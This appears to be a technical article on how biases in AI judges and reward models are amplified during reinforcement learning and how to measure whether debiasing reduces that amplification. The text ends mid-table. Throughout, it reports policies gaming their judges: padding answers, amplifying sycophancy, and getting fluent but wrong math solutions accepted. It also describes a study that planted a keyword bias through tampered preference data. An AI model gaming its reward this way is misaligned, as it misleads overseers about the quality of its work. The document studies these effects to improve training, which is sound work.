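# Measuring whether debiasing an AI judge's rewards reduced bias amplification in the trained policy

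## How a small bias in an AI judge grows during training, and what debiasing does

Developers usually finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but not a summary or a piece of advice, so scores for those often come from a second AI model, called the AI judge. Some judges are ordinary language models with written grading instructions. Others are reward models, which developers train to score any answer by using pairs of answers labeled to show which is better.

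Both kinds of judge have biases. The best known is that they tend to score the longer of two equally good answers higher. The difference may be tiny in any one comparison, but training selects on it thousands of times, and the trained model can end up writing answers twice as long as before. *Debiasing* means changing a judge, or its scores, so that a named feature such as length no longer raises the reward by itself. The test of a debiasing method is how the model trained on the corrected scores behaves.

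### The training loop

The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *starting policy* is the same model before this stage. The *training judge* is the judge that supplies the reward. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the training judge scores the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The next round starts from the updated policy.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a typical set-up. Two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B) graded them against criteria specific to that prompt. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied no reward and only graded the policies after training.

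Two update rules are common. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the score, and makes choices that score higher than predicted more likely. It also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move far from the version of the policy that wrote the answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the extra network and compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

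The judge's score is a *proxy reward*, a number that training raises as a stand-in for the better answers people want. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the optimisation needs a restraint for this reason. The usual restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, multiplied by a coefficient β. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, explain that a reward model is accurate only on answers like the ones it has seen, and that without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Some recipes still omit the penalty.

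*Best-of-N* sampling is a stand-in for training that takes little compute. It draws N answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, and a larger N selects more strongly for whatever the judge rewards.

### From a slight bias to a visible shift

With the KL penalty in place, the best possible policy has a known form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. For one prompt, take the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, differentiate with respect to each answer's probability, and require the probabilities to sum to one. The result is

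π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting policy, x the prompt, y the answer and r the score. Each answer keeps its starting probability, times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one answer scores β points more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7.

Now suppose that answer length L follows a normal distribution under the starting policy, with mean μ and variance σ², and that the judge's score is quality plus b·L, where quality has nothing to do with length. Then the formula multiplies the density of each length by exp(bL/β). Completing the square in the exponent gives

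−(L − μ)² / 2σ² + bL/β = −(L − μ − bσ²/β)² / 2σ² + constant

which is again a normal distribution with the same variance. Its mean has moved by **b·σ²/β**.

In an invented example, the starting policy's answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, the judge's bias adds 0.005 points per token, and β is 0.25. The average answer then grows by 0.005 × 60² / 0.25 = 72 tokens, to 272, even though the bias creates a difference of only 0.3 points between two answers 60 tokens apart in length. Halving the bias would reduce the shift to 36 tokens, while halving β would increase it to 144.

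Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version that does not assume a normal distribution. Under weak optimisation, the change in a feature's average is roughly the covariance of that feature with the score, measured on the starting policy's answers and divided by β (the paper uses β for the inverse of this quantity). For a feature that is either present or absent, the change also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the starting policy's rate of showing it. The change is therefore zero if the starting policy never shows the feature, because the judge has no examples of it to reward.

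They checked the direction of the effect on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others. Work on GRPO is consistent with this. *Cliff* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO pushes towards longer answers only when the correct answers in the policy's own samples are the longer ones. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, could predict the first flaw that training would exploit in runs against real AI judges by multiplying how often the policy showed the flaw by how often the judge accepted it.

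### When the bias takes over

A bias comes to dominate when quality is hard to raise and length is easy to raise. The formula for length doesn't show this because it leaves out quality. In the same model, average quality rises by its variance divided by β. If quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, quality and length each add 0.36 points to the average score. If the policy's answers are nearly all equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.1, quality adds only 0.04 points while length still adds 0.36, so nine tenths of the rise in reward comes from padding.

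GRPO can make this worse. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a length term is added to the reward and GRPO then normalises within the group, the length term steers the update even if the rest of the reward hardly distinguishes the answers. The paper is about length penalties, but a linear length bias is the same term with the opposite sign. If eight answers are equally good, all the spread in their scores comes from length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bias. The longest answer gets the same advantage whether the bias is 0.005 points per token or half that. So a correction that halves the bias, and with it the shift in the formula, may not change the update from such a prompt at all.

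Li and colleagues also measured the growth when they trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model. The average answer on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) also reports markedly longer answers after GRPO with a version of that reward model.

Longer answers are not bad in themselves, and some of the growth might be the price of better ones. The word *amplification* therefore needs a narrower meaning than growth. It is growth of a biased feature in the policy's answers beyond what better answers require, caused by training on the proxy reward. In this case there is evidence that most of the growth went beyond what was required, since a variant of the same training with a length correction scored 92.8 at almost the original length. (The benchmark's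 scores come from an automated judge, which is a weakness.)

### An extreme case

In an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), the share of answers containing the word "AI", an unwanted feature, rose from about 0.19 to 1.00 under PPO and from 0.20 to 0.60 under best-of-16. GPT-4.1 stood in for human annotators and ranked answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. It had no preference for the word. Given pairs that differed mainly in the keyword, it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

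Hahm and colleagues had first fine-tuned the starting policy, a Qwen2.5-7B model, to tie the keyword "AI" to answer quality. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good answer with the keyword or a poor answer without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality, but these rankings didn't separate the effect of quality from that of the keyword. A reward model trained on them scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. The researchers leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a link by itself.

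The paper's follow-up runs help separate the causes. With a weaker link between keyword and quality, best-of-16 still raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2%, but with a negligible link the rate did not rise. The tampered preference data was also used to train reward models for two clean models, which had no such link. Under PPO, the keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases came from the biased judge alone, and both final rates were far below 1.00.

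Best-of-N selection with four public reward models made the keyword more common, even though all four scored answers containing it lower in matched pairs. This happened because the better answers in this policy's output were the ones that contained the keyword. Correcting how the models scored the keyword itself would not have prevented this. An increase in a feature is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the judge is biased towards it.

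### What debiasing changes

The oldest correction is a **length penalty**, which subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.005 points per token cancels the shift, and one of 0.008 shortens the average answer by about 43 tokens. The right amount is hard to choose. Li and colleagues found that additive penalties of every size they tried quickly cut length and lowered task reward, because they favor short answers even when those answers are poor. Their alternative divides the score by a factor that grows with the answer's length relative to its group, so a short bad answer gains little. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a feature at its starting rate, but they have not tested it in training. That target suits agreement with false beliefs, which should never grow, but it may be too strict for length.

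A fixed penalty assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that their reward model's scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. The second approach therefore **removes a fitted length curve**. One version leaves the reward model unchanged, uses answers of similar length to estimate how much of a score is due to length, and subtracts that amount. Zhao and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the score from length alone, then retrain the reward model until its scores no longer correlate with that prediction. They acknowledge that people may want the detail in longer answers, in which case part of the fitted curve reflects quality.

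Other methods **separate length from quality inside the reward model**. Shen and colleagues jointly train a large main model and a small one on the same human preferences. The small model has a higher learning rate and receives input with random noise added, so it learns little beyond crude patterns such as length. They discard it before PPO and use only the main model for reward. ODIN, which Zhao and colleagues use for comparison, gives a single reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality.

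The last approach is to **train on counterexamples**, pairs in which the answer with the suspect feature is not the better one, so that the feature stops predicting the verdict. RRM does this by adding constructed pairs to the training data. Hahm and colleagues tried it on their tampered policy. Under PPO, the keyword rate peaked at 0.67 instead of 1.00, but the policy beat its starting version in only 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% with a reward model that did not suppress the keyword.

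All four approaches change the scores, which is easy to confirm. It is harder to confirm that they reduce bias in the trained policy, because a reward that looks unbiased on a fixed set of answers can still be biased on the answers that training produces. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also argues that removing one bias can redirect the training pressure to another.

Suppose the policy's average length in the worked example rises from 200 to 236 tokens during training with a debiased judge. If it would have reached 272 without the correction, the correction halved the growth. If it would have stopped at 236 anyway, the correction did not reduce the growth, even if the judge's scores look much better. The final length is the same in both cases, so measuring the correction's effect requires knowing what length the policy would have reached without it.

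## Which training runs to compare, and how to make them comparable

A developer has to train the policy again on the uncorrected reward to learn what it would have done without the correction. Comparing that run with the debiased one is not enough, because a bias can shrink for reasons unrelated to debiasing.

### What each run rules out

The baseline is the starting policy, with no further training. It answers the evaluation prompts under the same sampling settings as every later policy.

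The next run to compare uses the uncorrected reward, with the same starting policy, prompts, algorithm and β as the debiased run. It shows whether the policy in the worked example would have stopped at 236 tokens without the correction, and which side effects the correction causes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, GRPO with the stronger of two length penalties brought the average answer to 170 tokens, against 204 without a penalty, and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left accuracy at the starting policy's level, so training alone did not cause the drop.

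A run can use a trusted reward when something other than the judge can check the answers, as with math problems that have known solutions. If quality doesn't rise even in this run, the training recipe may be too short or the policy too weak, so flat quality under the judge is no evidence against the judge. The run also measures how much extra length better answers require. Suppose the average answer grows from 200 to 215 tokens under a trusted reward. Amplification is then 272 − 215 = 57 tokens with the uncorrected judge and 236 − 215 = 21 tokens with the debiased one, so the correction removed 63% of it. Open-ended advice usually has no trusted reward, so human ratings have to be used instead.

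The remaining run is a control, with a correction of equal size that is unrelated to length. Weakening the reward weakens training, which then amplifies every feature less. A correction can therefore reduce length growth without doing anything specific to length. With PPO, the simplest control multiplies the uncorrected scores by a constant so that their spread matches that of the debiased scores. GRPO divides scores by their spread, which cancels the constant, so a developer can instead shuffle the real length corrections among the answers to the same prompt. The amount each answer loses is then unrelated to its own length. If length grows as little under the control as under the debiased reward, the correction only weakened training.

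If the debiased run loses quality, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends extra runs that subtract only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction gives better quality than the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something people value.

### Why equal training steps are not enough

In the formula for the best policy, the score appears only as r/β, so multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. The ranking of answers and the judge's accuracy on test pairs stay the same, but the policy moves a different distance from the reference policy.

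In the worked example, a "correction" that only halved every score would reduce the growth in length from 72 tokens to 36, the same reduction as halving the length bias. But it would also cut the gain in quality from 0.36 points to 0.18, whereas halving the bias would leave that gain unchanged.

Real corrections usually do some of both, because removing part of the length bias also removes part of the spread. The table below shows this for the same example, with quality and length independent and normally distributed. In that case the KL divergence, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), equals the variance of the scores divided by 2β².

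| Reward | Standard deviation of scores | Growth in length (tokens) | Gain in quality (points) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.42 | 72 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Length bias halved | 0.34 | 36 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Uncorrected, shrunk to the same spread | 0.34 | 57 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Length bias halved, rescaled to the original spread | 0.42 | 46 | 0.46 | 1.44 |

The control with equal spread shows that debiasing accounts for 21 tokens of the 36-token difference and weaker training for the other 15. A plain before-and-after comparison would attribute all 36 to debiasing.

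A correction can also increase the spread of the judge's scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that this happens when the removed part of the score was canceling another part. For example, a judge may reward both length and directness, while long answers tend to be less direct. Removing the reward for length lets directness count in full, which widens the spread and makes training stronger.

When the algorithm normalizes scores by dividing them by their current spread, a correction that shrinks the spread makes every remaining difference count for more, including differences due to other biases. The spread also changes as the policy changes, so a rescaling chosen before training won't stay right. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore advises reporting the spread both on a fixed set of answers and during training.

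### Comparing at equal KL, and along whole curves

Rescaling the debiased scores to the original spread is the easiest remedy, but it only equalizes the input to training. A more direct method is to save checkpoints throughout each run, measure their KL divergence from the starting policy, and compare checkpoints with equal KL. The KL should be the total per answer, because a per-token average can make a policy that pads its answers look closer to the starting policy than it is.

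The choice of a single KL value is still arbitrary, which is a reason to plot quality against KL for the whole run. The standard source for this plot is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the scores from both the proxies and the 6-billion-parameter model.

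The proxy score kept rising, while the score from the large "gold" model rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − γd)

PPO: R = d(α − γ log d)

Here α sets the early gain and γ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2γ). Larger proxy models had a smaller γ, so optimization could go further before quality fell. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

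In a side experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty acted like stopping early on the same curve. They warn that this may depend on training settings. Shrinking the reward is equivalent to strengthening the penalty, so a correction that merely weakens training should leave the policy at an earlier point on the uncorrected curve. A correction that works should produce different curves, with shorter answers at each KL distance and quality at least as high.

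*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It plotted win rates, judged by GPT-4, against KL. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the curve but did not relieve overoptimization, and may have made it worse. A comparison at a single KL could have missed this.

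The size of the judge's training set also matters. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) found that quality grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Past a certain point, more optimization gains nothing without more data. Some debiasing methods change M by adding counterexamples or discarding pairs. The developer should then train the uncorrected judge on the same number of comparisons as the debiased one. Otherwise, the two curves will differ for a reason unrelated to bias.

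KL is a fair way to compare runs only when they use the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain, and they note that a policy can also move in directions that affect neither score. KL is still a better measure than step count. In their runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a modest difference in speed between two runs soon becomes a large difference in KL.

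### When best-of-N can replace training

For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone. Rank all the answers that the starting policy might give to a prompt by their score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a random answer, u is uniform. For the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1), and the average of log u is −1/N. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore log N + (N − 1)(−1/N), or

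**KL = log N − (N − 1)/N**

For N = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats. Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, which is correct if no two answers tie. Many AI judges give whole-number scores, so ties are common. Ties and repeated answers make the true divergence smaller, so the formula then gives an upper bound.

Best-of-N is convenient for comparing judges. Both judges can score the same pool of answers, and without ties, the original and the debiased judge select at exactly the same KL. Multiplying a judge's scores by a positive constant doesn't change which answer wins, so the two judges' scores don't need to be on the same scale. *Reward Bias Substitution* accepts either best-of-N or a short training run for checking a correction under optimization.

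But best-of-N can only select from what the starting policy already writes. If one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that the judge overrates, a sample of 16 will include it about once in 600 prompts. Training can make the same trick common, because each round starts from a policy that uses it slightly more often than the last. The keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues had a gap of this kind between best-of-16 and PPO. Increasing N helps very little, since even N = 60,000 reaches a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the starting policy. If best-of-N still favors long answers after debiasing, the correction needs more work; otherwise, a training run is still necessary.

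### A trusted-reward run in practice

Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) shows how much a run trained on a trusted reward can change the conclusion. The paper examines what determines how quickly and thoroughly a policy learns to exploit its judge, though it does not test a debiasing method.

Wang's policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, briefly fine-tuned on worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They initially solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The eight judges came from four model families. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and answered whether the solution was right. The reward was how strongly the judge leaned towards "Yes". Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty, and did two to four runs for each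 of 12 combinations of policy and judge.

| Judge | Policy | Largest gain in accuracy | Accuracy at step 150 | Share of answers accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | +0.015 | 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.000 | 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | +0.026 | 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | −0.021 | 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | +0.032 | 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 |
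| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | −0.038 | 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | −0.018 | 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | +0.037 | 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | +0.030 | 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | +0.034 | 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | −0.005 | 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | +0.003 | 0.465 | not logged |

No combination gained more than 0.04 in average held-out accuracy at any point, yet acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang logged it. To check whether the judges were responsible, he repeated the recipe with the correct answers as the reward, using two runs per policy and 500 test problems. The 1.5B policy improved by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge's reward was the reason its accuracy had stayed flat. The 0.5B policy improved by only 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), which is compatible with no gain, so its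 lack of improvement under a judge can't be attributed to the judge.

Accuracy on the training samples would have been misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations because randomly sampled answers had become more like the policy's single most likely answer. With the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy under random sampling rose by 0.13 after 50 steps, while the accuracy of its most likely answers rose by 0.004. The same thing happened early in the runs that rewarded correct answers.

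The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a bad plan or an arithmetic error. In 11 of the 12 combinations, they were shorter than the wrong answers that the judges rejected, so a length correction would have targeted the wrong feature.

Wang's main finding was that policies fooled the better judges less thoroughly. A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had a rank correlation of −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) with how thoroughly it was eventually fooled. The evidence on speed is weaker. In a pair of judge and policy combinations that Wang picked in advance, the one with the larger capability gap reached his main threshold 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the theory that hacking is slower when the judge is far more capable than the policy. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's ability.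 A blind test of early warning signs on three new judges was also inconclusive, and the result for the one judge smaller than its policy fit neither prediction.

Wang's accuracy analysis also calls for caution because he chose it after seeing results and did not run a test that could exclude small gains. Single runs gained up to 0.085. The size of the difference between judges also depended on the measure used. In the first stage, the 1.5B and 7B judges differed by a factor of about 3 to 4.5 in steps but about 2.5 in KL.

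### Seeds and starting policies

Two runs with identical settings still differ, because the random seed changes which answers the policy samples and therefore what it learns. With the 7B judge, three of Wang's four runs of the 1.5B policy passed his main threshold at steps 51, 88 and 90, and the fourth had not passed it by step 150.

An interval computed over prompts doesn't include this variation between training runs. It describes how much the result for these particular trained policies might change with other test questions. Adding questions narrows the interval but gives no information about what another training run would have produced. The intervals for Wang's runs on correct answers are computed over prompts. The two runs had similar gains for the 1.5B policy (0.058 and 0.050) but different ones for the 0.5B policy (−0.008 and 0.052).

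Lambert draws the same distinction between evaluation noise and training noise. Repeated evaluations of the same models during the development of Olmo 3 had a standard deviation of 1.24 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 3 and 0.22 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Averaging several evaluations reduces that noise, but measuring training noise requires more training runs. Lambert also recommends training with several seeds to find the strongest model, which makes sense for a product. A comparison, however, has to report every seed and give each reward the same amount of tuning. Otherwise the debiased reward may win because its developers tried more seeds or tuned it more.

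In the comparison, each run should count as one observation. Suppose the average length varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 tokens. With two runs per reward, the usual 95% interval for the difference between two rewards is about ±43 tokens, too wide to detect the 36-token effect in the worked example. With four runs per reward, it is about ±17 tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* used four seeds for each strength of its length penalty.

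The effect of a correction also depends on the starting policy, and running more seeds doesn't address this. In the worked example, the shift in length is b·σ²/β, so a policy whose answers vary by 30 tokens instead of 60 would grow by 18 tokens instead of 72 under the same biased judge, leaving a correction much less to remove. Other features can differ just as much, and *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same correction can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another. It advises testing at least two starting policies that don't descend from the same earlier model. Two sizes from one family, like Wang's policies, are a weaker test because they probably share many tendencies.

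Comparing three rewards (uncorrected, debiased and given an irrelevant correction) with four seeds and two starting policies takes 24 training runs. Adding a trusted reward raises the total to 32. Developers who can't do that many runs can first use best-of-N to discard weak corrections, then do the full set only for the correction they intend to use.

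## Tracking length, style and other features through training

To compare runs, the developer must take the same measurements in each. The starting policy and every saved checkpoint answer one fixed set of prompts. A script or a grader measures a list of features in the answers, and the developer plots each feature over training, with a separate line for each run.

### The checkpoint procedure

The prompts should come from outside the training data and resemble the questions users will ask. Some should need a long answer and others a single sentence, because a length bias can affect the two differently. Every policy answers the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel out when the policies are compared.

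*Reward Bias Substitution* measured length on 50 held-out prompts, with four answers to each. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 60 tokens, as in the worked example, the average of 200 independent answers has a standard error of about 4 tokens. The real error is larger because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. A set of this size can detect a difference of 36 tokens between two policies but not one of 5 tokens.

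The token limit in these tests should be well above the limit in training. Otherwise it cuts off the longest answers, and the plot understates how much length grew. Checkpoints should also be frequent, since a feature can rise and fall again before the run ends.

The developer should choose the features before looking at the results. If ten independent features are each tested at the 95% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. *Reward Bias Substitution* counts a feature as changed when its drift exceeds a noise band, such as 1.96 standard errors. It does not adjust for the number of features, because it treats a missed side effect as worse than a false alarm. This is reasonable if the developer then checks each alarm on new seeds and prompts.

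### What to measure, and where each measurement errs

Length in tokens is the easiest feature to measure. Different models split text into tokens differently, so every policy's output has to be measured with the same tokenizer. If the policy reasons before it answers, the reasoning and the visible answer need separate counts, since debiasing the rewards may shorten one and lengthen the other.

A script can measure the use of lists and headings by counting the lines that begin with a bullet, a number or a heading mark. It will mistake some code comments for headings and count the numbered steps of a math solution as decoration. Longer answers have more lines, so the share of lines with formatting is more informative than the total.

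Hedges are phrases that express uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". A word list finds most of them but also counts the "may" in "you may cancel within 14 days", which gives permission. A language model can classify hedges more accurately if it is not the training judge and a person checks a sample of its labels. Neither method shows whether the uncertainty was justified. A length correction is likely to affect hedging, because hedges make responses longer.

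Stated confidence is easier to check against the facts. The policy answers a factual question and gives a probability that its answer is correct. The average probability means little without the accuracy, so two further measures compare them:

- *Expected calibration error* sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers.
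- *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the stated confidence carries no information.

Adding five percentage points to every probability a policy states changes its calibration error but not its AUROC. Both measures use the probability the policy gives when asked, which may not match how assertive it sounds in ordinary answers.

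Agreement with a mistaken user is harder to measure. In a common test, the policy answers a question, the user asks whether it is sure, and the grader counts how many correct answers turn into wrong ones. A policy that changes its answers at random also scores badly on this test. If training changes which questions the policy gets right at first, the test also covers different questions at each checkpoint.

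The choice of measure can change the result. *Reward Bias Substitution* measured agreement with the poster in two ways, using 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. One measure was the answering model's separate verdict on whether the poster was at fault, and the other was a language model's label for whether the open-ended answer endorsed the poster. The two measures matched on only 72% of the answers. After adjustment for model and post, endorsing answers were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, while the verdicts had no reliable relation to length. A correction that changes length might therefore appear to affect agreement under one measure and not the other.

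Counting the factual claims in each answer helps distinguish padding from content. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and removes repeats. If length rises by half and the number of distinct claims stays the same, most of the extra text is probably padding. But the splitting is inconsistent, since the same sentence can yield two claims or five. Invented claims also count as much as true ones unless someone checks them. Some useful text, such as a worked explanation, adds few new claims.

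### The share of amplification removed

A single number can summarize how much of the unwanted growth a correction prevented. It is one minus the debiased run's excess drift divided by the uncorrected run's excess drift:

**share removed = 1 − (debiased − reference) / (uncorrected − reference)**

The reference is the average the feature would have without amplification. The simplest choice is the starting policy's average. Suppose the starting policy averages 200 tokens, the uncorrected run ends at 300 and the debiased run ends at 220. The uncorrected run ends 100 tokens above the reference and the debiased run ends 20 above it, so the share of amplification removed is 1 − 20/100, or 80%.

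That choice treats all growth as unwanted. If a run on a trusted reward reaches 215 tokens, the reference should be 215, and the share becomes 1 − 5/85, or about 94%. The share changes with the reference even though the trained policies are the same, so a report of the share has to include the reference.

Zero drift is therefore the wrong target when better answers are longer. A debiased policy that stayed at 200 tokens would have a share of 118%, meaning the correction also removed length that the better answers needed. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two methods of removing length bias from reward models more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. For agreement with false beliefs, the starting rate is still the right reference.

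The share is unreliable when the uncorrected run hardly drifts, because the denominator is close to zero. Even in the invented example, an error of 10 tokens in the debiased average could change the share from 94% to as little as 82% or as much as 106%. The three lengths should always appear beside the percentage.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) published enough lengths to calculate the share for real runs. They trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on three tasks. Average length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (long answers to general questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions) and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (conversations). They then tried many changes to the training, four of which appear below. The percentages removed are calculated from their published averages, with the starting length as the reference. The figures in brackets show how often language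 models acting as simulated annotators preferred the result to that of ordinary PPO.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardize the reward | 78% (49%) | 15% (46%) | 34% (41%) |
| Triple the KL penalty | 85% (45%) | 13% (45%) | −9% (43%) |
| Add mismatched answers to the reward model's data | 70% (49%) | 2% (58%) | −51% (44%) |
| Balance the reward model's data by length | no result | 202% (57%) | 34% (44%) |

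The same change removed most of the growth in length on one task and almost none on another. A negative share means that the answers grew more than under ordinary PPO. The share is also a poor guide to quality. Tripling the KL penalty removed 85% of the growth on WebGPT, but the annotators liked the answers less. With length-balanced data, the Stack policy's answers became much shorter than they were at the start, and the annotators preferred them.

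### How much of the reward gain came from length

Reward can rise during training because answers of the same length get better or because answers get longer. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. They then averaged the differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers it held from both policies. This average estimates the gain that does not depend on length, and the rest of the gain comes from the change in length.

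Here is an invented case with only two buckets and 100 answers from each policy.

| Bucket | Answers before | Average reward before | Answers after | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–219 tokens | 80 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 300–319 tokens | 20 | 2.0 | 80 | 2.1 |
| All | 100 | 1.2 | 100 | 1.9 |

The total gain is 0.7 points. The gain within each bucket is 0.1, and so is the weighted average. The other 0.6 comes from the 60 answers that moved to the longer bucket, where rewards are a full point higher. Only 14% of the gain would have occurred at unchanged length. With equal numbers of answers from both policies, the two parts always add up to the total, because for each bucket

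w₁r₁ − w₀r₀ = ½(w₀ + w₁)(r₁ − r₀) + (w₁ − w₀)·½(r₀ + r₁)

where w is the share of answers in the bucket, r is their average reward, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. The first term is the gain within the bucket and the second is the effect of moving.

In the real runs, the gain within buckets made up 2.0% of the total on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The Stack figure may be high because the starting answers were close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

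The method requires both policies to have answers in the same bucket. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so the 2.0% is based on few answers. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share on WebGPT rose to 15.1%, which is still a small part of the gain.

These percentages describe the training judge's reward, so they are limited as evidence about quality. The gain from longer answers may partly reflect useful detail, and the gain within buckets may partly come from another bias, such as one toward confident wording. A bucket may also contain different questions before and after training. Using scores from a more trusted evaluator and comparing answers to the same prompt would address much of these problems.

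### A length penalty that changed more than length

The length-penalty experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, mentioned earlier for its drop in trivia accuracy, is the most direct evidence that correcting for length can change other features. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The training judge was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and the reward was its score minus λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each of the 12 runs (four seeds per setting) lasted 600 steps, with four answers per prompt, a KL penalty of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

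The researchers measured the final policies' stated confidence on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the policies' answers against the reference answers. The researchers also used MMLU, the multiple-choice test, to check general ability. Brackets show 95% intervals that account for variation across both seeds and test questions.

| Measure | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
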